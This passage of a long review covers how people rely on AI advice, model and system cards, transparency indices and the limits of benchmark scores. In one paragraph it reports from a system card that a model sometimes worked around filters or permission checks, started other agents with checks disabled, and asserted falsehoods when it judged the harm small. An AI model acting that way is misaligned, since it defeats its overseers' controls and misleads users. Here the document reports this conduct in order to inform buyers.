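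The older measures, RAIR and RSR, are less useful for assessing the same doctor. Her RAIR is 75% and her RSR is 25%, which add up to 100% even though she could do much better. The best policy has an RSR of 86% but a RAIR of only 69%, because it rejects the tool's advice on the 8 unclear scans where the tool is right. Anyone looking at RAIR alone would conclude that the doctor uses correct advice better than the best policy does.

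### Three earlier experiments, re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it would have beaten their results in almost every condition. Even the framework's rational decision-maker gained little from having the human answers as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. They also found that telling participants the AI's accuracy left a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, while the reliance losses were similar.

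The second experiment is closer to the doctor's situation. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely. The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the appropriate level, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so an explanation that only made people more cautious could have recovered just a small part of it.

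In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in the groups' performance. Guo and colleagues report that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In an appendix, however, they describe the opposite effect on reliance loss, so this result is less secure than the other two.

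These calculations require an estimate of how often each side is right in similar cases, which is difficult when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume that the experimental data show the true probabilities exactly. This comes close to giving the rational decision-maker hindsight, and probably makes people's discrimination look worse than it was. When they grouped similar cases together to get a more cautious benchmark, poor discrimination was still the main source of loss in the law school experiment.

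### What participants need to know

A shortfall from the benchmark isn't necessarily the participant's fault. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Their paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, appeared in 2025 under the title *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. Hullman and Hartline also worked on Guo's framework.

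Participants need to know their options, what could turn out to be true, how the researchers will score them and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. One of the paper's examples is a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. In a simplified version, the researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time, for delayed and punctual flights alike, and that both kinds of mistake count equally against them. But they do not tell them how many flights are delayed. If half are, a predicted delay is 80% likely to happen, and participants should avoid the flight. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the chance is about 31%, and they should book it despite the prediction. Researchers who say participants followed the AI too often are therefore criticising them for guessing the wrong delay rate.

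Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers could score the decisions against a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to identify the best decision, and only 7 scored answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay.

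Schemmer and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. Their program was normally 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it would judge exactly half of them correctly. They described the program to participants in general terms but gave no accuracy figures. Participants without highlighted words judged 55.5% of the reviews correctly on their own, so when they disagreed with the program, they were right slightly more often than it was. Schemmer and colleagues describe the low RAIR as severe under-reliance, but someone who had to either always follow the program or always ignore it would have done better to ignore it.

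Even if an experiment gives participants too little information, researchers who assign AI help at random can conclude that the help caused any improvement in decisions. In Hullman and colleagues' view, they cannot also conclude that the people without help were biased or used their information badly.

### Decisions with no known right answer

The measures described so far all require knowing which answer was right. Benk and Sokol object that this suits only some of the decisions people make with AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the left path has no trees to shelter under, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

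By the measures above, the hiker's reliance was appropriate because the advice was correct. Benk and Sokol think this misses most of what made the decision hard. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience, so which path was shorter may not have been the most important question.

Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between *small-world* problems, in which people can list the options, the possible events and their consequences, and *large-world* problems, in which they can't. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory of rational choice Hullman and colleagues draw on, considered it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems. According to Benk and Sokol, calibration presupposes a small world. It requires a known right answer, a decision whose goals and options are already fixed, and a standard that doesn't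 change. But talking to an AI can change what a person wants, and so what counts as good advice.

Benk and Sokol add that relying on AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. People also adopt rules, follow routines or take small steps that they can reverse. Researchers who study calibration examine whether an AI is trustworthy enough to delegate a decision to, but often not whether delegating was a good strategy. Benk and Sokol would like AI tools to help people with the earlier stages too, such as working out their goals and alternatives.

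They argue that a better formalisation would not answer their objection, because Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. They accept Hullman and colleagues' evidence that experiments often leave the problem underspecified, but disagree that studies without a formal standard should count as mainly descriptive. They think this would exclude the settings that matter most.

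Hullman and colleagues had already addressed much of this in an earlier paper. They use the rational decision-maker only as a standard for comparison and don't assume that people behave rationally. In their view, researchers may study open-ended decisions, including what the participants value, but should not then judge participants by a standard the researchers never gave them. They also argue that anyone who rejects this theory of rational choice should defend another standard with equal rigour. The formal approach can also take account of what people already know, since researchers can ask for their own predictions first and include them in the analysis.

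The two sides agree more than the hiker example suggests. Hullman and colleagues also refuse to judge a decision by its outcome. In their view, someone who takes an umbrella because of a sensible forecast has not made a mistake if it stays dry, so they would not count the injury itself against the hiker. They could also object to scoring the tool on distance alone if the hiker's goal was to get home safely. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone could specify the hiker's options, and the likelihood and severity of each possible accident, well enough to calculate a best choice. This seems unlikely for a stranger in fog. But Benk and Sokol offer no measure to replace the ones they criticise, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success.

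The formal approach better describes repeated decisions with agreed goals and answers that someone can eventually check, such as detecting faulty parts, sorting fake reviews from real ones, or reading scans when a biopsy will later confirm or refute the reading. A hospital's purchasing manager could use this approach to test a tool on local cases with known diagnoses, and find out how often doctors should follow the tool and whether they can tell when to do so. Benk and Sokol's account better describes decisions such as whether to change careers or have a risky operation, where part of the task is to work out what one wants. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

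In a single conversation, a doctor can ask a chatbot whether two drugs interact and whether an elderly patient should continue an exhausting treatment. She can look up the answer to the first question. The second depends on what the patient values, and no later test will show that the chatbot was right.

Language models also make the measures harder to apply in practice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that most earlier experiments used systems that predict a single label, so researchers could treat reliance as accepting or rejecting it. A chatbot may instead return five paragraphs, of which the doctor uses one, checks another and ignores the rest. Raees and Papangelis consider measures for such output highly underexplored, partly because the same answer can have different value for different users. Researchers can still apply the formal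 approach to individual factual claims in the answer, but they must then decide separately how much each claim affected what the doctor did.

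## Model cards and other documentation

Before a hospital tests an AI tool on local cases, its purchasing manager will probably read the developer's documentation, which may be a model card. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed this format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a page or two that would help people judge whether it suited their purpose. One of their sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs.

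| Field | What it covers | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | A neural network that first learned to recognise faces |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses that are out of scope | Finding smiling photos, for example, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age, gender, skin type, camera and lighting, of which the developers could test only age and gender |
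| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them | Rates of several kinds of error, such as missed smiles |
| Evaluation data | What the developers tested the model on, and why | Part of a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for training, or an outline if the details are secret | Another part of the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Wrong "smiling" labels were most common for older men |
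| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them | The photographs show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No results by skin type, a known source of error in such programs |

The "intended use" field is a good place for developers to state what Jacovi and colleagues call contracts, the particular things a user may trust a model to do. The "factors" and "quantitative analyses" fields together require *disaggregated evaluation*, which reports results separately for each group or condition. A detector that classifies 95% of faces correctly could still misclassify a third of older men's faces if few of the photographs show older men.

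This format suits a program with one task. For language models, which have no fixed task, the largest AI companies now publish far longer documents.

### Datasheets, factsheets and system cards

Several related documents differ from model cards mainly in what they describe. A *datasheet* describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed the format, based on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The format includes questions about why its creators made the dataset, how they collected the data, whether the people in it consented, and who maintains it.

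A *factsheet* describes a finished AI service, which may contain several models. Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed it in *FactSheets* (2019), basing it on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared three documentation formats, including model cards and factsheets, and found that only the factsheet included an account of how the supplier will keep the system accurate over time.

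A *system card* describes a model together with the safeguards and other software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere, and credits Meta with formalising the idea of system cards. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how, for example, Facebook and Instagram rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports, much of which cover a new model's risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Google calls its documents model cards and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes", so a document's name is a poor guide to its contents.

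Documentation for a hospital's chatbot could include datasheets for the medical texts used in fine-tuning, a system card from the company that trained the language model, and a factsheet from the firm that sells the chatbot. For a leading model, the system card is the most likely of these to exist, but the people who wrote it have probably never seen the chatbot.

### One system card and three readers

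Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager is considering products built on Fable 5.1. She would learn that Anthropic's filters still block some harmless cybersecurity requests, which might annoy the hospital's IT staff. She would also find results from two general tests on health questions, which might help her rule out a weak model but not choose between two products built on the same one.

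She would also have trouble comparing Fable with a rival, because Anthropic ran most of the tests on its own models itself and took most of the figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Published figures can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and on 22 September OpenAI revised the card's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

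The Anthropic card is more useful to a software firm building a medical product. When Mythos 5.1 answers factual questions without looking anything up, it declines less often than its predecessor and gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The firm might therefore connect the model to a medical library or instruct it to say when it is unsure. Anthropic also found that the model follows instructions to assert something false more readily than Anthropic's other recent models, if it judges that little harm would result. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored during its own use, the model worked around filters or permission checks, or started other agents with those checks turned off, behavior too rare for most firms to discover in their own testing.

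But the firm would learn very little about the training data. Anthropic describes it in one paragraph as a mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, without naming any of the datasets. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data in one sentence. If the firm plans to test the model on published exam questions, it cannot check whether they were in the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about Anthropic's previous release, also lists that model's size and architecture as undisclosed.

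An ordinary user could learn from the card's introduction that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, that it produces only text, and that its quality varies between languages. The increase in wrong factual answers would also matter to her, but it appears in a dense summary alongside sandbox vulnerabilities and covert side tasks. She also could not easily estimate her chance of getting a bad answer from the test results. OpenAI warns that it built some of its safety tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

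OpenAI also publishes a short overview of GPT-6 Astra. Its seven numbered points all concern safety, such as resistance to misuse and whether the company can monitor the model's reasoning. A patient could not use it to find out whether the model gets drug doses right.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words. They wanted to see whether the most useful findings would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or around two hours of reading each. Even someone who read them all would struggle to compare the models, because companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Some cards consist largely of capability scores, while others deal mostly with safety.

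Many people rely on someone else to read system cards for them, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses can be as long as a book. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that much of a system card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but contains nothing surprising. That material may be valuable to a regulator or to a researcher who later investigates an accident, but it makes the card worse for almost everyone else.

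### How complete the documents are

Most models come from much smaller developers, who share them on the website Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of the site's model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). About three-quarters had a section on training, but fewer than a fifth had one on limitations or on evaluation, and about 2% covered environmental impact. Developers most often described how they had made the model, which they already knew, and least often included information that required extra tests or might discourage people from using the model.

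Model cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues identified safety content mainly by keyword search, so these figures probably overstate how much the cards contain. They found many general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested this or when it happened.

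They also found that cards rarely describe in any standard way what a model has inherited from other models, which the 2019 format was not designed to cover. Developers often train a model partly on the output of other models, and it can acquire some of their behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. Without this information, a firm that adapts the model cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from, or whether it shares a weakness with a model the firm has already rejected.

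*Model Cards Revisited* examines a much smaller sample more closely. Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 requirements from ethics guidelines and documentation formats and checked ten model cards against them. Five cards were for models that earlier studies had praised for their documentation, and five were for models that were popular at the time. All ten had information about the quality of the data, training or results. Six included some assessment of risks, four of them from the praised group. None explained what factors affect the model's accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues had given this its own field.

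*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most and least popular of 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety keywords in its card. These results are compatible, because Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500 models, nearly all of which have a card, and because a long card full of code examples can help programmers get started without describing any risks.

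The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, is the main measure of openness for the companies behind the best-known models. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. The Index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three editions of the Index.

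| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own search for the other six |

The method changed both times, so the rise and fall in scores do not necessarily show a rise and fall in openness. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in their reports to the Index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, Wan and colleagues revised many of the indicators, with more emphasis on how companies acquire data and what happens after release, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding these companies doesn't fully explain the lower average, because scores also fell for Amazon (by 2 points), Anthropic (5), Google (6),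 OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Harder indicators might explain some of those falls.

Specific disclosures that a company has stopped making are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025, when it was one of the top three scorers, it no longer did.

Scores within the 2025 edition are easier to compare because the same indicators applied to every company. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose this much and still sell AI, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. The subjects on which companies disclosed least included training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Most companies published many test results, but none adequately disclosed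 how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

The Index measures whether information is public, not whether anyone understands a company's models better as a result.

### Whether documentation changes what readers believe or do

Researchers have studied what these documents contain much more than what people do with them. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and saw a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that cards make people more willing to use a model. It does not show that people downloaded models suited to their needs, since a persuasive card could also raise downloads of an unsuitable model.

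Boyd's *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021) is more encouraging. She asked engineers to think aloud while working with an unfamiliar dataset, and those who had a datasheet raised ethical problems more readily than those without one. But they were professionals with a task to do and the datasheet in front of them, so they had far more reason to read it than a typical chatbot user has.

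An experiment on the general public had less clear results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how familiar such an image was to the AI, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Beforehand, participants received one of five introductions:

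- no example assessments
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was not
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the assessment of the same lesion

The last introduction most resembles a card's "caveats" field. After each case, participants rated their trust in the assessment and estimated its accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far these ratings were from the AI's actual performance.

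The researchers conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. "Reliably" seems generous, because they compared trust with six measures of performance and the disclosure made a significant difference in three. In those three, the group that learned about limitations differed only from the group that saw no examples. Its estimates of accuracy also differed from those of the group that saw two confident examples, in four of six comparisons. On a general trust questionnaire at the end, differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how inclined people already were to trust AI.

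The cases participants saw seemed to affect the calibration of their trust far more than the introductions they were given. There were five sets of cases, and the AI performed better in some than in others. The set a participant received explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions explained a further 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the AI's assessments were.

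But much of that 31% could come from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates every assessment at 70 will appear perfectly calibrated if the AI is right in 70% of her cases, and 20 points too trusting if it is right in 50%. The set of cases would then explain her calibration completely, although she had learned nothing from it. The trust ratings themselves don't have this problem. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in those ratings, and the introductions explained nearly as much, 5.4%.

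Participants also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since they never saw the true diagnoses and could not learn which of the AI's assessments were wrong. A doctor who later receives biopsy results might improve. The participants did not have to act on the assessments, so the experiment measured their beliefs about the AI rather than their reliance on it.

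### Standard documents or models that readers can question

People who learn little from a description of a model might learn more by trying it. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues argued that standard model cards mainly suit readers with expertise in machine learning, while analysts without that training increasingly use the models too. Their interactive card described a model that classifies the sentiment of a text and let readers test it on their own sentences. The researchers interviewed 30 people, first experts and then non-expert analysts, as they used standard and interactive cards. They concluded that interaction can help non-experts make sense of a model, but that the card must guide them, for example with plain language and clear warnings. The interviews did not measure whether anyone then relied on the model more appropriately.

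The case for letting readers ask their own questions is stronger for a language model than it was for a sentiment classifier, because no developer can anticipate every use. A doctor knows what she needs to ask and can often recognise a bad answer. Trying the model can also correct assumptions that a reader would not think to check, such as that a coding agent cannot open certain files.

People who test a model themselves try too few questions. If a purchasing manager tests a chatbot on 20 typical cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. She would need about 300 cases without an error to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 responses, she would need about 30,000 cases. Unlike developers, most buyers can't test on that scale. They also can't learn from testing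 where the training data came from or what the developer has decided not to support.

Because everyone reads the same text, a standard document also lets a buyer compare two products field by field and an investigator later establish what the developer disclosed. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover a model's ancestry, the origins of its safety training and the conditions under which its safeguards fail. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, want cards that software can read, with an identifying number for each known safety hazard and a record of whether the developer has fixed it. Security teams already track ordinary software flaws this way. A hospital could then learn automatically that a model inside a product it uses has a new problem.

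Standard fields can also go out of date. Campsie and colleagues note that companies often invent new tests because the old ones no longer measure the abilities or risks that concern them, and that many models now score near the maximum on familiar tests. A fixed list of tests would make cards easier to compare but gradually less informative. Fields such as training data, version history and unsupported uses have less of this problem because they stay relevant however capable the models become.

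The two approaches suit different questions, and a careful buyer would use both. She could read a standard card to rule out products that do not support her purpose, then test the rest on a few hundred local cases with known answers. Her results would hold only for the version she tested, so she would still need a dated record of changes to know when to test again. With Fable 5.1, that could have been soon, because Anthropic announced its successor on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card came out (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

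## Evaluation results as evidence for a particular use

Most of the scores in model cards and system cards come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 95% on a benchmark of medical questions, and a hospital's purchasing manager concludes that doctors there can rely on about 95% of its answers. Her conclusion depends on five assumptions:

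1. The benchmark measures the ability the hospital needs.
2. The model did not see the questions during training.
3. The developer ran the test under conditions like the hospital's.
4. The average holds for the hospital's own cases.
5. The product the hospital buys behaves like the model the developer tested.

The score alone doesn't show whether any of these is true.

### What the benchmark measures

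Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of ability presupposes a theory of what the ability is. For a program that detects one rare disease, the theory is simple. The program should find the disease when a patient has it and raise few false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure of this ability because, if one patient in 100 has the disease, a program that never reports it is 99% accurate.

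General-purpose models have no single intended use. MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, is meant to test general understanding and reasoning, but one question may require factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning. If a new model scores higher, it is hard to tell which of these improved.

Averaging the answers also assumes that every question is equally informative. Imagine two models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right. The first fails on badly written questions, which strong and weak models get right about equally often. The second fails on questions that strong models almost always get right and weak ones don't. *Item response theory*, which test designers use for many adaptive exams, would rate the first model higher. In its simplest form with one ability, the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ is

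$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_i$ reflects the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Jo and Wilson do not claim that this theory is the correct one for AI. They want evaluators to state which theory they are using, because different theories can give different verdicts on the same answers.

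Medical benchmarks often consist of exam questions, which supply the relevant facts and ask for one answer, whereas a doctor usually has to find the facts first. For *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine cases in which models and human doctors had to question a simulated patient, request tests, make a diagnosis and outline a treatment. Other physicians graded the results and gave the lowest marks for how completely the diagnosis covered the patient's conditions and complications, which a multiple-choice question with one right answer cannot measure.

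The same problem affects governments that want to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to help check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. None met all of their criteria, which included realistic tasks, tasks specific to the public sector, and results on cost and fairness. These criteria are demanding, and a department could combine several benchmarks to meet them. But Rystrøm and colleagues note that officials spend only a small part of their time making discretionary decisions and much more on administration and coordination, so an agent could do well on a benchmark that tests such decisions and still be bad at most of an official's work.

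### Questions the model has already seen

If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions and answers, it may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this *contamination*. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

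Outsiders can rarely check whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, so one precaution is to keep the questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, publishes some of its questions but keeps most hidden so that models cannot memorise the answers, according to Texas A&M (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for others to judge the questions' quality. A hospital that tests a product on its own unpublished cases avoids both problems, provided the supplier doesn't later train on them.

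### GPT-6.2 Astra and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. A model receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to the benchmark's organisers (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

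The organisers had explained the two setups in September, when they tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In the Standard setup, the model can save notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

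| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for about $48,000 | 98.4% for about $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to none. The setup affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

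OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is fairer. ARC Prize chose a generic setup to make models' weaknesses visible and comparisons fair, whereas commercial developers tune the software around a model to suit it, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* summarises the company's broader argument that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. That seems right, and it means the generic setup isn't neutral either, since it may suit some companies' models better than others'.

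Which score is more relevant depends on the user. A firm building a product with OpenAI's latest interface can preserve the model's reasoning too, so the adapted result is closer to the performance it will get. A firm that wants to switch easily between suppliers may have to do without such features, which makes the standard result more relevant.

Comparing results from different setups is a mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from a different setup, called Standard. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. On the Standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

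Much smaller changes to a test can also affect its results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, answer order and number of worked examples. The accuracy of one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, varied by 26 points, mostly because of the number of examples. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-1.5B, varied by only 4 points. Both are far weaker than current commercial models, so the effects may differ in size for those models.

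Jo and Wilson express the general problem as an equation:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the model's result on question $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its underlying ability on that question. The next three terms are the effects of the question's wording, the model's settings, and the context, such as the instructions the model receives. The last term is random error. Adding more questions to a benchmark averages out the random error but does not remove the effect of a setting that stayed the same throughout the test, so a very large benchmark can give a precise result for conditions that no customer will use.

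Even a perfect score in the right setup is evidence only of the ability tested. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems, but that most user feedback has been negative because the model often fails to understand what the user wants. Testing the model on a game with a fixed goal wouldn't reveal that failure.

### A 95% average that hides a group at 70%

Disaggregated results can show whether an average applies to a particular user. Suppose two tools answer 1,000 questions about drug doses, 100 of them about patients with kidney failure.

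| | Questions | Tool A correct | Tool B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 900 | 880 (97.8%) | 838 (93.1%) |
| Kidney failure | 100 | 70 (70%) | 92 (92%) |
| All questions | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 930 (93%) |

Tool A has the better average, but 30 of its 50 mistakes fall in the tenth of the questions that concern patients with kidney failure. In a kidney clinic where 60% of questions concern such patients, its expected accuracy would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 97.8%, or about 81%. Tool B's would be about 92%. A clinic that chose by the published average would buy the tool that is less accurate for its own patients. A doctor who knew only the average would also trust tool A too much for the patients who are most at risk from a wrong dose.

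Splitting up results leaves fewer questions in each group, which makes the accuracy estimates less precise. With 70 correct answers out of 100, the tool's true accuracy for that group probably lies between 60% and 78%. If the tool had instead answered 7 out of 10 correctly, the range would be about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use.

Splitting results into many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a tool has a true accuracy of 95% for every group, and a developer reports results for 40 groups of 20 questions each. There is a 47% chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower. It therefore helps to test enough cases in each group and to choose the groups before seeing the results, for a medical reason such as failing kidneys removing a drug more slowly.

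Looking at individual mistakes is even less reliable. *Measured or Real?* examines how reliably a single combination of wording and settings shows which questions are difficult for a model. Reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any of the 15 models, where 1 is perfect. If a buyer runs a test only once, some of the failures she studies may be due to how she happened to phrase the questions.

### Right once or right every time

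An average score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variations on one task and tested 18 models.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently within a family of questions, the five averaged only 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The least consistent model in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6%, although it could find at least one right answer in almost every family.

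Random mistakes would produce a fall of roughly this size. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, because 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. If the top models had failed completely on 3% of the families and never elsewhere, their consistency would have stayed at 97%. Instead, they got at least one right answer in every family, so their mistakes seem to have been scattered among tasks they could do.

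Scattered mistakes are hard for users to anticipate. A doctor who has seen a model read one chart correctly can't safely assume it will read the next one correctly. But she can be warier of questions that involve visual perception, since 73% of the wrong answers involved it and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

Consistency matters most when nobody checks each answer. If a model runs an automated process with 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result, the process will succeed only 54% of the time. A doctor who uses the same model to suggest ideas, and discards the bad ones, can tolerate more errors.

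These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. They had started from examples that people shared on social media, and they also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

### From the model to the product

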